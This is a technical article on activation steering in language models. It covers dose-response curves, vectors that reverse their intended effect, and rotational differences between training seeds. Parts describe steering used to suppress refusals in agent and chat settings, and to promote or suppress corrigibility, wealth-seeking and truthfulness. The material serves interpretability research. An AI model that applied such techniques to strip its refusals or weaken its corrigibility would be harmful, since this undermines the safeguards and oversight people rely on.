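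Researchers look for the strongest effect that leaves the model usable. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) required steered replies to keep at least 90% of the coherence of a normally behaving model. The usable range of doses also depends on the layer. In Llama-3.3-70B, large doses of a compassion vector severely damaged coherence beyond layer 30 of 80.

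Raj limited how far accuracy could fall on three question-answering benchmarks when steering seven behaviours in four models. Even with a limit of 3 percentage points, steering raised perplexity on other text by an average of 6.6%. The increase in loss closely followed the dose, measured as a fraction of the activation's length, with a rank correlation of 0.82. In free-text replies at these settings, both adding and subtracting the hallucination vector raised the average hallucination score from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale of 0 to 4. If that increase is real, it looks more like a general disturbance than control over hallucination.

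### Potency, efficacy and EC50

Pharmacology has terms for comparing dose-response curves. Efficacy is the largest effect that a drug can produce, and potency describes how small a dose it needs. The usual measure of potency is the EC50, the dose that gives half the maximum effect. A lower EC50 means higher potency. A common formula for a curve that rises and then levels off is

$$R(D) = R_0 + (R_{\max} - R_0)\,\frac{D^k}{D^k + \mathrm{EC}_{50}^{\,k}}$$

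where D is the dose, R₀ the response without it, R_max the level at which the curve flattens, and k its steepness.

Suppose a vector has an EC50 of 5 in its source model and 20 in a target model. Some vectors need a similar fourfold increase in dose when moved between training seeds. If the maximum effect is 1 in both models and k = 2, the transfer ratio (the effect in the target divided by the effect in the source at the same dose) depends heavily on the dose.

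| Dose | Effect in the source | Effect in the target | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 80 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The vector seems almost useless in the target model at a dose of 5 but almost fully effective at 80. A single ratio cannot show whether a vector needs a larger dose or has a lower maximum effect.

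Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, found this problem when moving vectors within the same model between single-turn chat and an agent set-up, where the model uses tools and their results over several turns. Pinto measured eight dose-response curves in each setting, across six models. Each "cell" is one model with one steering aim. In the "bypass" cells the aim was to suppress refusals, and the other cells are labelled "induce".

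Five cells were suitable for auditing the ratio of the effect in the agent setting to the effect in chat. A ratio above 1 means that the agent setting amplifies the effect.

| Cell | EC50 in chat | EC50 as an agent | Range of the ratio across doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, induce | 4.8 | 5.9 | 0.07 to 1.11 |
| OLMo-2-7B, bypass | 17.9 | 12.4 | 0.59 to 3.88 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, induce | 17.8 | 17.5 | 0.91 to 2.01 |
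| Qwen2.5-7B, bypass | 17.0 | 6.2 | 0.87 to 2.61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, induce | 33.0 | 20.6 | 0.84 to 10.05 |

In each of these cells, the agent setting amplified the effect at one dose and weakened it at another. Cells could also have similar ratios even when the dose they needed changed in opposite directions. The ratio was 1.00 for Llama at a dose of 9 and 1.04 for the Qwen2.5-7B induce cell at a dose of 53, but Llama needed a larger dose as an agent, while Qwen needed a smaller one.

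A change in potency alone would not make the ratio cross 1, as the fourfold example shows. The curves must therefore also differ in another way, such as their steepness or a loss of effect at high doses. In all five cells, Pinto found that shifting one curve along the dose axis explained the differences better than rescaling its effect. But in three cells, the size of the shift depended on the response level at which Pinto measured it.

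The fitted maximum responses in the two settings agreed to within 0.012, but Pinto does not conclude that efficacy was equal. In a bypass cell, steering can reduce refusals no further than zero, and reaching zero in both settings doesn't show how many refusals there were to remove in each.

Activation length does not explain the shifts either. Activations were 9% to 14% shorter in the agent setting in all five cells, which should strengthen the effect of any given dose and lower every EC50, but Llama's EC50 rose. However, this is the only clear increase in the study, and its confidence interval includes zero under a stricter rule for excluding high doses.

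Expressing the dose as a fraction of activation length makes models more comparable than using the raw coefficient, but equal fractions can still produce different effects. Pinto later added Gemma-3-12B, whose EC50 was 2,320 in chat and 1,434 as an agent. The chat EC50s then differed across models by a factor of up to 479, or about 22 after dividing each by the model's average activation length.

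One cell that Pinto excluded shows how a collapse can look like a reversal. In the induce cell of OLMo-2-7B, the agent's response was 0.995 at a dose of 30 and −0.005 at a dose of 43, where only about 1% of outputs were still coherent. A curve fitted through the collapse put the agent's EC50 20.4 above the chat value, whereas the doses at which the measured responses crossed 0.5 put it 3.6 below. Pinto describes the response as inverting, but it only fell to about zero. Reversals at ordinary doses, where the text remains coherent, need a different explanation.

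## When steering in one model has the opposite effect

Even in the model it came from, a steering vector can push the model away from the intended behaviour at a moderate dose, while the text is still coherent. A reversal after moving a vector to another model, such as the one McCann claims, is therefore hard to interpret unless the vector worked reliably in its source model. Four patterns can look like a reversal within one model, and each has its own test.

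| Pattern | Test | Result that identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal on some inputs | Measure the signed effect on each input separately | The average effect is positive, but the effect on some inputs is negative |
| Reversal on average | Average the signed effect over new inputs, at several positive and negative doses | Adding the vector weakens the behaviour and subtracting it strengthens the behaviour |
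| Reversal past a certain dose | Sweep the dose, comparing each result with the unsteered model and checking coherence | The effect is positive at small doses and negative at larger ones, while the text is still coherent |
| Change of sign between samples | Build the vector several times from different texts | Some of the vectors point in opposite directions and have opposite effects |

### Inputs that respond in the wrong direction

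Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found that steering had the opposite effect on some inputs in two chat models, Llama 2 with 7 billion weights and Qwen 1.5 with 14 billion. They built difference-of-means vectors for 40 multiple-choice datasets, most of them about one trait or behaviour. For each question, they measured the log-odds of the answer that shows the behaviour against the answer that does not, at seven multipliers of the raw vector from −1.5 to 1.5. They fitted a straight line to the seven points and called its slope the steerability, and an input with a negative slope anti-steerable. Every behaviour had some anti-steerable inputs, and in several datasets they made up almost half.

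The mean effect of steering can be positive even when steering lowers the log-odds on some inputs. For example, if it raises the log-odds by 1 on seven inputs and lowers them by 0.8 on three, the mean effect is +0.46. Lower log-odds on about half the inputs do not indicate a reversal on average, because a vector with no consistent effect would produce the same result.

The answer format explained part of the problem. Tan and colleagues had balanced the data so that the target answer was equally often A or B, or "Yes" or "No" where those were the options. Steering still worked better when the target answer had a particular label, which was B for one corrigibility dataset and A for a dataset about self-awareness. Models were generally easier to steer towards "Yes" than "No", but neither A nor B was generally favoured. These labels explained much of the variation between inputs in some datasets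 but left most of it unexplained in others.

This can happen in balanced data. Suppose steering raises the log-odds of the target answer by p, and separately raises the log-odds of A against B by b. The total effect is p + b when the target is A and p − b when it is B. With p = 0.3 and b = 0.8, the effects are +1.1 and −0.5. Because half the targets are A and half are B, b cancels out of the mean, which is +0.3, but the inputs whose target is B are still anti-steerable.

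### Agreement and separation as predictors

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for properties of the training activations that predict these failures. They used 36 datasets of the same kind and the same Llama 2 model. At a multiplier of 1, steering lowered the log-odds of the target answer on about a third of the test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset. The overall share was between 29% and 43% across seven training prompt formats, which differed in whether they included instructions, worked examples and an answer already filled in.

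One predictor is directional agreement. If Δᵢ is the difference between the two activations in pair i, and s is the steering vector, agreement is the average cosine between them:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\Delta_i\cdot s}{\|\Delta_i\|\,\|s\|}$$

The other predictor is how well the two groups separate along the steering vector. Braun and colleagues measured this with the discriminability index, which divides the gap between the groups' mean projections, m₊ and m₋, by their typical spread:

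$$d' = \frac{|m_+ - m_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12(\sigma_+^2+\sigma_-^2)}}$$

The eight cheerful and not cheerful texts used earlier show how the two measures differ. When the texts are matched column by column, each cheerful activation is exactly (3, 0) away from its partner, so the agreement is 1. The groups still overlap along that direction, with means 3 apart and a variance of 2.5 each, which gives a d′ of 1.9. Exchanging the partners of the first two texts lowers the agreement to 0.66 but leaves the steering vector and d′ unchanged, because only the agreement depends on how the researcher pairs the texts.

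In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis on the same datasets, Braun (2025) reports that both measures correlated significantly with the average effect and with the share of anti-steerable inputs. Datasets with high agreement and well-separated groups had larger effects and fewer reversals.

The correlation with effect size may partly reflect the dose. The length of a difference-of-means vector satisfies

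$$\|s\| = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\Delta_i\|\cos(\Delta_i, s)$$

so high agreement makes the vector longer. In the thesis, the more steerable datasets also had longer individual differences. At a fixed multiplier of 1, these datasets therefore received larger doses. The share of anti-steerable inputs is better evidence, because at small doses a change in the dose alters the size of an effect but not its sign.

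Both measures describe a whole dataset and do not identify the inputs on which steering will have the opposite effect. The evidence also comes from only one model and only multiple-choice questions.

### Vectors that change between samples

Building a vector from a new set of texts gives a slightly different direction. How different depends on the number of texts and on how well the individual differences agree. If the differences have equal lengths and an average cosine of c with one another, two vectors built from separate sets of n pairs have a cosine of roughly

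$$\frac{nc}{1+(n-1)c}$$

For c = 0.1, this is 0.53 with 10 pairs and 0.97 with 250. For c = 0.02, it is 0.17 with 10 pairs and 0.84 with 250. Averaging over enough pairs can therefore produce a stable vector even when the individual differences barely agree. Such a vector may still fail on many inputs, so stability and reliability need separate tests.

The measurements are consistent with this. Braun and colleagues found that vectors built from 5 to 30 random examples varied widely, while those built from 200 to 500 had cosine similarities above 0.99. In the thesis, Braun drew 25 subsets of each size and compared their vectors with one built from 500 pairs. Most datasets reached a cosine similarity above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150, and the more steerable datasets generally needed fewer pairs. The subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference vector, which raises the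 similarities somewhat.

These figures measure how far the directions drift, not how often one changes sign. Two very noisy vectors are more likely to be nearly at right angles than opposed. Braun and colleagues built vectors from the same questions using different prompt formats, and the vectors performed similarly on average even though the cosines between them were as low as 0.07.

A principal component can change sign simply because both v and −v fit its definition, so an algorithm may return either. The difference of means doesn't have this ambiguity, because the order of subtraction fixes its sign.

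### Reversal only past a certain dose

Researchers need the whole dose curve to identify this pattern. Suppose steering changes the log-odds by +0.3, +0.2 and −0.4 at multipliers of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and by −0.3, −0.6 and −0.9 at the matching negative multipliers. Steerability, as Tan and colleagues define it, would still be +0.26, because a single slope averages over the reversal at 1.5.

Clear examples are hard to find. Even the collapsed curve in Pinto's experiments fell only to about zero.

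### Vectors with the opposite effect on average

In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) describe "inverted-steering vectors", which detect a property well and point towards examples of it, yet suppress the property on average when added. Reversing the sign of one of these vectors makes it promote the property, so it becomes useful for steering. Reversing the sign would not repair a vector that fails on a third of inputs, because the vector would then fail on the other two thirds.

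These vectors steer the outputs of single attention heads, not the whole residual stream. Each head produces a short vector, which a fixed matrix maps into the residual stream. Torop and colleagues computed the difference of means for that short vector and added multiples of that difference to the head's output.

Their definition has three parts, each with a threshold.

1. Discriminability: the vector's AUROC must be high, with texts that show the property scoring higher.
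2. Effect size: the behaviour must be much stronger at some negative dose than at some positive one.
3. Monotonicity: the behaviour must weaken fairly steadily as the coefficient rises, which they measure as a rank correlation between the two.

The effect size is

$$s_{\text{isv}} = \max_{\alpha_{\min}\le\alpha\le 0} g(\alpha) \;-\; \min_{0\le\alpha\le\alpha_{\max}} g(\alpha)$$

where g(α) is the average score for the behaviour and the limits mark the doses at which the output is still usable. A regular-steering vector has the positive and negative ranges exchanged, and its rank correlation must be positive.

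The monotonicity condition is needed because both ranges include zero, so the effect size is never negative. A perfectly regular vector has an s_isv of 0, but a bend in its curve or some noise is enough to make the value positive. The condition still admits some mixed cases. The curve in the previous section reverses at the largest dose, but its rank correlation of 0.61 would pass the 0.5 threshold for a regular vector.

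Torop and colleagues searched Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B for steering vectors for corrigibility, wealth-seeking, myopia, refusal and truthfulness. In the main experiment, they steered every attention head whose AUROC was at least 0.85 (0.80 for truthfulness), using more than 40 coefficients between −200 and 200. They scored behaviour from multiple-choice answers, and discarded a coefficient if it produced more invalid answers than the unsteered model did or if over 80% of the answers were the same option.

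For each of the 15 combinations of model and property, they picked the three inverted and three regular vectors with the largest effects on one set of questions, then remeasured them on new questions. Many of the 45 inverted vectors reversed the effect strongly and steadily. One for wealth-seeking in Qwen had an AUROC of 0.97, a rank correlation of −1 and an effect size of 0.5. They also demonstrated four inverted vectors in free-text replies, which a judge model scored for the behaviour.

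The measurement was repeated, so chance is unlikely to explain the strongest cases. Because only the three largest effects in each combination were selected, the results show that inverted vectors exist in all three models but not how common they are. They also don't show that a difference-of-means vector for the whole residual stream would be inverted, since that vector combines the contributions of many heads.

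### How a direction can detect a property and suppress it

Activation along a direction can increase with a property in ordinary text while a later component applies a negative weight to it. The following numbers are invented for illustration.

Two attention heads, A and B, detect cheerfulness. A outputs 1 and B outputs 3 on a cheerful text, and both output 0 on any other text. A later component, C, subtracts A's output from B's, and the log-odds of a cheerful reply equal C's output. The difference-of-means vector is therefore 1 for A and 3 for B.

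| Text and intervention | A | B | C = B − A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful, unsteered | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Not cheerful, unsteered | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Not cheerful, A's vector added | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Not cheerful, B's vector added | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Not cheerful, both vectors added | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Not cheerful, A's vector subtracted and B's added | −1 | 3 | 4 |

A is a perfect detector, with an AUROC of 1, but adding its vector makes a cheerful reply less likely. In ordinary text, A rises only when B rises by more, and B's larger rise outweighs A's negative influence on C. Steering A alone raises A without raising B, so only the negative influence remains. Similarly, a thermostat's thermometer reads high in warm rooms, but artificially raising the reading turns the heating off.

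Adding both vectors still promotes cheerfulness, because together they imitate the full change that occurs in cheerful text. This is why steering can have an inverted effect at one head but the usual effect when the vector is for the whole residual stream. Subtracting A's vector while adding B's raises the effect from 2 to 4.

### The response of later heads

Testing every head by generating and scoring text is slow, so Torop and colleagues looked for a sign of inversion inside the model. They steered one head and measured whether later heads that also detect the property shifted towards the property or away from it.

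Let μ_up be the difference-of-means vector of the steered head and μ_dwn that of a later head. For a question q, let a(q) be the later head's output without steering and a(q; αμ_up) its output with steering. The inner-product response is

$$\kappa_\alpha = \frac{\mathbb{E}_q\big[(a(q;\alpha\mu_{\text{up}})-a(q))\cdot\mu_{\text{dwn}}\big]}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}_q\big(a(q)\cdot\mu_{\text{dwn}}\big)}}$$

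The numerator is the average change in the later head's detection score. The denominator is the standard deviation that score normally has across questions. A value of −0.5 means that steering lowers the score by half a standard deviation on average.

The representation response summarises this across coefficients, as the slope of the best straight line through κ plotted against α:

$$\Gamma = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\alpha,\kappa_\alpha)}{\operatorname{Var}(\alpha)}$$

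In the illustration, C takes the values 0 and 2. If half the texts are cheerful, C's standard deviation is 1. Adding A's vector once (α = 1) lowers C by 1 and adding B's raises it by 3, so the inner-product responses are −1 and +3. The representation responses are the same because C changes linearly.

In a real model, Torop and colleagues average Γ over all later heads that detect the property well enough. They call the result the spoof score because steering makes those heads detect the property as present or absent. A negative score predicts that the vector will steer in the opposite direction from the one intended. They measure at the last token of the question, before the model generates anything. For corrigibility in Gemma, computing the response at one coefficient took 3 seconds on one graphics card, while generating free-text replies took 2 minutes and 50 seconds.

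Among the 90 vectors, the spoof score separated inverted from regular ones with an AUROC of 0.91. Its sign alone classified 81% correctly, with about 17 errors. Stricter criteria for effect size and monotonicity left 36 vectors, on which the AUROC rose to 0.99. All 90 were selected as strong cases, so ordinary heads with weak or mixed effects may be harder to classify.

Torop and colleagues describe the geometric difference as "a diagnostic correlate" of the vectors' causal roles, not an explanation of them. A negative response shows that later heads shift away from the property, but not which connections cause the shift. The negative weight in the illustration is one possible cause, but their experiments do not establish it as the actual one.

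### Correcting the signs

They then used the score to modify Inference-Time Intervention, the method of Li and colleagues. The original method selects the heads that best detect a property and steers them all with the same sign. If some heads' vectors are inverted, they counteract the others, so the modified method reverses the sign for every head with a negative spoof score.

For the comparison, Torop and colleagues promoted and suppressed each of five properties in three models, for a total of 30 experiments, and a judge model scored the free-text replies. For each version of the method, they used validation questions to choose the number of heads and the coefficient, allowing at most 5% of replies to be degraded. Correcting the signs improved the result in 27 of the 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%. The largest gain was for corrigibility in Gemma, and the three experiments that did not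 improve were all in Qwen.

Truthfulness in Gemma shows what the correction can do. The table gives the average score for truthful answers, from 0 to 1.

| Aim | Unsteered | Original method | With corrected signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote truthfulness | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Suppress truthfulness | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

The original method raised truthfulness when the aim was to suppress it. The rise is small given that each score has a standard error of about 0.02.

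The original and corrected methods used different steering strengths. For promoting truthfulness in Gemma, the settings selected by validation were 16 heads and a coefficient of 0.25 for the original method, and 8 heads and a coefficient of 8 for the corrected one. Since 0.25 was the smallest coefficient available, this suggests that no stronger setting of the original method helped on the validation questions. The gain therefore comes from both the new signs and the much larger coefficient they made useful.

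### Comparison directions of equal length

A negative effect can also come from the steering vector's length rather than from what its direction represents. Comparing its effect with those of vectors of the same length in other directions helps distinguish the two causes.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, made this comparison with function vectors, which average the outputs of selected attention heads on prompts that demonstrate a task. These are not difference-of-means vectors, because they involve no subtraction. The tasks were changing verbs from present to past tense in Qwen2.5-7B and translating English into Spanish in Llama-3.1-8B. Each test prompt contained ten examples with their answers shuffled, and steering was meant to restore the correct answer to a final question.

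Each comparison direction was scaled to the length of the function vector. One was the natural change, which is the activation on the correctly ordered prompt minus the activation on the shuffled one. Another was the average of 45 such changes from other prompts, which is a difference-of-means vector. The effect is the change in log-odds between the correct answer and an alternative, scaled so that 1 equals the gain from replacing the last token's activation, at every remaining layer, with its value on the correctly ordered prompt.

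| Direction, at equal length | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector for the task | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector for a different task | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Average natural change | 0.613 | 0.085 |
| Natural change for the same prompt | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Random direction | 0.175 | −0.316 |

In Llama, the random direction pushed the model away from the correct answer (95% interval −0.50 to −0.17), so a negative on-target effect is not enough to show that a vector represents the property in reverse. In Qwen, three other directions did at least as well as the function vector, so a positive effect there is weak evidence that the vector's particular direction matters. The experiment used only one random direction per model, and the interval covers only variation between prompts. A test for reversal would need many random directions to measure the variation between them.

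The function vectors were also 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. When scaled down to the natural length, they had effects of only 0.007 in Qwen and 0.017 in Llama. Steering with shorter vectors might give different rankings.

### Effects tied to literal labels

Shih and colleagues also tested whether steering followed the meaning of an answer or its literal label. They kept the task fixed and assigned the correct answer first to one arbitrary label, 0, and then to the other, 1. Let g₀ and g₁ be the change that steering causes in the log-odds of label 0 against label 1 under the two assignments. Then

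$$S = \frac{g_0-g_1}{2}, \qquad T = \frac{g_0+g_1}{2}$$

S is the part of the effect that follows the correct answer when its label changes, and T is the part that stays with the label. S and T correspond to p and b in the earlier example with answers A and B.

| Model | Vectors tested | S (95% interval) | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | −0.315 (−0.391 to −0.236) | −1.094 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | −0.250 (−0.278 to −0.218) | 0.225 |

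Without steering, Qwen followed the assigned labels on 93.3% of the pairs and Llama on 70.3%. Keeping only the pairs that a model solved under both assignments made S more negative, so confusion about the labels does not explain why S is negative. Shih and colleagues conclude that the vectors do not carry an abstract signal for "correct answer".

Adding and subtracting S and T recovers the two average effects. In Llama, they were −0.03 when label 0 was correct and +0.48 when label 1 was correct, so steering worked against the correct answer in both cases, but only barely when it was label 0. In Qwen, they were −1.41 and −0.78, so steering favoured label 1 under both assignments. Testing only one assignment in Qwen would therefore have shown a success if label 1 was correct and a reversal if label 0 was correct.

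## Why separately trained models differ by a rotation

The coordinates of the residual stream are largely arbitrary, so one can rotate the whole stream, adjust the weights to match, and get a model with exactly the same outputs. A steering vector that works reliably in the original model may still fail in the rotated copy.

### Rotating a whole model

Let R be any d × d orthogonal matrix. We can replace every state h with Rh and keep the outputs the same by changing the weights in two ways.

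- Everything that writes to the stream gains a factor of R. Each token's embedding vector e becomes Re, a layer's output matrix becomes RW_out, and any bias b that the layer adds to the stream becomes Rb.
- Everything that reads from the stream undoes the rotation first. A layer's input matrix becomes W_inRᵀ, and the unembedding matrix becomes W_URᵀ.

A token's state now starts at Re. Normalisation divides it by its length, which R does not change. Leaving that division aside, the layer reads

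$$W_{\text{in}}R^\top(Rh) = W_{\text{in}}h$$

because RᵀR = I, so its attention heads or feed-forward network compute exactly what they did before. If the result is z, the layer's output brings the stream to

$$Rh + RW_{\text{out}}z = R(h + W_{\text{out}}z)$$

which is the old sum, rotated. The same happens at every later layer, and the unembedding matrix removes the rotation at the end.

*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves this result and uses it to shrink models. Every layer needs the same R because each adds its output to the outputs of the layers before it. *ARO* (2026) points out that most research on transformer symmetries concerns changes within a single attention block, whereas this symmetry couples all the layers.

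In the three-word model used earlier, a quarter turn changes the unembedding vectors of "good", "bad" and "chair" to (0, 1), (0, −1) and (−1, 0), and the final vector to (0.69, 0). The scores are still 0, 0 and −0.69, but the direction for positive sentiment is now (0, 1) instead of (1, 0). Adding the old steering vector, 0.69 × (1, 0), to the rotated model lowers the probability of "chair" from 0.20 to 0.11 but leaves "good" and "bad" equally likely, so it has no effect on sentiment. If R were a half turn, the same vector would promote "bad", but most rotations don't invert a vector's effect.

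Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested the symmetry on a model with 200 million weights. They multiplied every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream by a random rotation or its transpose. The model's loss was about 3.02 nats, and it rose on average by much less than it varies between training seeds.

### Gains and mean subtraction

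The argument above assumed that normalisation only divides by length. RMSNorm, the usual choice in recent models, divides by the root mean square of the coordinates, which is the length over √d, and then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain. Applying the gains before a rotation rather than after it can change the result. With gains of 2 and 1, the vector (1, 0) becomes (2, 0), and a quarter turn then gives (0, 2). Rotating first gives (0, 1), which the gains leave unchanged.

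The solution is to move the gains into the matrices that read the normalised state, by multiplying column i of each matrix by gain i. The last set of gains goes into the unembedding matrix. The model still computes the same function, and the remaining normalisation commutes with any rotation R.

LayerNorm, the older method, also subtracts the mean of the d coordinates from each of them. This removes the state's component along the all-ones direction, (1, 1, …, 1), so LayerNorm treats that direction differently from all others, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes. Ashkboos and colleagues move the subtraction into the embedding and the layers' output matrices, so that everything entering the stream already has a mean of zero. LayerNorm then does the same as RMSNorm, and one can rotate the model freely.

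If a model keeps its LayerNorm, as Pythia does, a rotation is an exact symmetry only when it maps the all-ones direction to itself or its opposite. This restricts only one direction out of 512, and it doesn't affect steering because every layer subtracts anything added along that direction.

### Random starts and the Adam optimiser

The symmetry makes rotated copies of a model equivalent, but it doesn't guarantee that training produces them. Random initialisation is one reason to expect that training does. If the starting weights are drawn independently from one zero-mean Gaussian distribution, multiplying a weight matrix by R gives a matrix that was just as likely to be drawn, so the starting model is equally likely to have any orientation.

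Plain gradient descent preserves this symmetry. The gradient for the rotated weights is the rotated gradient, so training from a rotated start gives a rotated version of the original result. If two seeds learned the same solution apart from its orientation, the rotation R between them would be uniformly random (Haar-distributed).

Adam, the optimiser used to train most language models, breaks the exact rotational symmetry. It divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, so on the first step every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by about the same amount. For two weights with gradient (3, 4), the step lies along (1, 1). In coordinates rotated so that the gradient is (5, 0), the step lies along (1, 0), which is (0.6, 0.8) in the original coordinates, so the rotated training run moves in a different direction. Learned gains also break the symmetry during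 training, because each gain scales one particular coordinate.

Trained models do show signs of preferred coordinates. In a model of width 1,280, Elhage and colleagues found 20 to 60 coordinates with extreme values in a typical layer. Features in random orientations would spread over many coordinates and rarely produce such extremes. The extremes persisted without LayerNorm's mean subtraction and per-coordinate gains, and further experiments made rounding error an unlikely cause. The Adam optimizer was the most likely remaining cause, though they did not prove it. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2025) found that Adam trains transformers less well after a random rotation of the parameter space.

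Two models trained with Adam from different seeds needn't share coordinates. Adam treats all coordinates alike, so swapping two of them throughout a training run, or reversing the sign of one, gives an equally likely run. A feature may be concentrated in a few coordinates in each model, but not the same ones. Adam therefore weakens the case for a uniformly random R, which might be unusually close to a permutation of the coordinates with some signs reversed.

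### Fitting the rotation

To estimate R for two particular models, researchers run both on the same texts. For each token t they record the activation in the source model, a_t, and in the target model, b_t, and subtract each model's mean. Orthogonal Procrustes fitting then finds the orthogonal matrix that brings the two sets closest together:

$$R = \underset{Q^\top Q = I}{\arg\min}\ \sum_t \|Qa_t - b_t\|^2$$

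An orthogonal matrix leaves lengths unchanged, so after expanding the square only the products b_t · Qa_t depend on Q, and the task is to make their sum as large as possible. Let M be the sum of the matrices b_t a_tᵀ, with singular value decomposition M = UΛVᵀ. Here U and V are orthogonal, and Λ is diagonal with entries that are never negative. Then

$$\sum_t b_t\cdot Qa_t = \operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Lambda\, U^\top Q V\right)$$

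where tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. Because UᵀQV is orthogonal, none of its diagonal entries can exceed 1. The sum is largest when all of them equal 1, which makes UᵀQV the identity and gives

$$R = UV^\top$$

For example, suppose the source activations (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2) correspond to (0, 1), (0, −1), (−2, 0) and (2, 0) in the target. Then

$$M = \begin{pmatrix}0 & -8\\ 2 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix}0 & -1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

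The singular values of M are 8 and 2. Procrustes fitting replaces both with 1, which leaves the quarter turn. For other matrices, the result can be a reflection. *ProcrustesGPT* (2025), a paper on compressing language models, calls all orthogonal matrices rotations for brevity, and McCann also uses the word in this loose sense.

The singular values also indicate how firmly the activations determine each part of R. Suppose the first coordinate varies between −10 and 10 and matches in both models, while the second varies between −0.1 and 0.1 and is mostly noise. The identity matrix and the reflection that reverses the second coordinate fit almost equally well, since their total squared errors differ by less than 0.1% of the activations' total squared length. Noise therefore determines which of the two is selected, and a steering vector along the second coordinate would have an arbitrary sign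 after being mapped with this R.

### Distance from the identity

If two models shared their coordinates, R would be the identity matrix I. McCann measures how far it is from I by the Frobenius distance, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of R − I. Since RᵀR = I,

$$\|R-I\|_F^2 = \operatorname{tr}(R^\top R) - 2\operatorname{tr}R + \operatorname{tr}I = 2(d-\operatorname{tr}R)$$

The distance therefore depends only on the trace of R. Each diagonal entry of R is the cosine of the angle between a coordinate direction and its rotated image, so the trace divided by d is the average of these cosines. This average is the same for any set of d perpendicular directions.

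If R is uniformly random, it is equally likely to send a unit vector v in any direction, so the cosine between Rv and v is distributed like one coordinate of a random unit vector. Its mean is 0 by symmetry. The squares of the d coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d and the cosine has a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 0.125 at width 64 and 0.044 at width 512. The trace of R has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so R's distance from the identity is close to √(2d), or 11.31 at width 64 and 32.00 at width 512.

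The gradient that determines the effect of a small dose is rotated by R in the target model, but the steering vector is copied over unrotated. If R is uniformly random, the vector should have a weak on-target effect that is as likely to be positive as negative. We wouldn't expect a consistent sign reversal, because that requires the cosine between the vector and the rotated gradient to be well below zero.

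The distance doesn't show which directions have moved. In two dimensions, the quarter turn and the reflection (x, y) → (x, −y) both have a trace of 0 and a distance of 2, but only the reflection leaves the horizontal axis in place.

### McCann's models and measurements

McCann's toy model has two layers, width 64 and 104,448 weights. It reads sequences of three kinds of brackets and, at every position, outputs the current token, the nesting depth and whether the sequence is still valid. He trained two groups of five seeds with AdamW, a version of Adam. In the shared group, seed 0 trained normally, and the other four seeds used its trained embedding and output matrices, which were kept frozen so that only the interior weights could differ. The seeds in the independent group shared no trained weights.

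For the larger test he used nine public seeds of Pythia-70m, which have six layers and share no input or output weights. He took seed 1 as the reference and fitted a rotation between it and each of the other eight at seven depths, giving 56 matrices.

He judged each rotation partly by whether a sparse autoencoder trained on one seed worked on another. The autoencoder's encoder turns an activation into a long list of feature strengths, most of them zero. Its decoder reconstructs the activation by multiplying each feature's column by that feature's strength and adding the results. The explained variance is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, 0 for one no better than always predicting the mean activation, and negative for anything worse.

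In the table, the trace is not a figure that McCann reports. It follows from his distances by the formula above.

| | Toy, shared weights | Toy, independent | Pythia-70m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance expected for a random R | 11.31 | 11.31 | 32.00 |
| Measured distance | 9.4 to 10.7 | 10.80 to 11.25 | 31.99 on average |
| Trace implied by the distance | 6.8 to 19.8 | 0.7 to 5.7 | 0.3 on average |
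| Explained variance before rotation | Negative at every internal site | −1.53 to −0.58 | −2.11 to 0.75 |
| Explained variance after rotation | 0.976 to 0.990 | 0.965 to 0.987 | 0.85 to 0.99 |

An autoencoder trained on one seed's activations thus fails on another's, but one fitted matrix almost fully corrects the failure. This is good evidence that the seeds' activations are not directly interchangeable. Part of the failure could come from a difference in mean activations, which is not a rotation. McCann does not report how well the autoencoder does after correcting only the mean.

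The high explained variance after rotation is weaker evidence that the individual features match. McCann also gave the toy autoencoders random Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and the explained variance was 0.94 to 0.98. The autoencoders apparently reconstruct almost any vectors with the right covariance, so a high score after rotation may mean only that R has aligned the covariance.

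A stricter comparison gave lower numbers. McCann ran one seed's autoencoder on two seeds and correlated each feature's strengths across the same tokens. Rotation raised the average correlation in the toy's shared group from 0.03–0.51 to 0.27–0.74, depending on the site. In Pythia, it raised the average from at most 0.08 to 0.25–0.44. He concludes that the rotation accounts for most of the difference between seeds. But even a correlation of 0.44 means only 19% shared variance, so much of the difference in Pythia remains unexplained.

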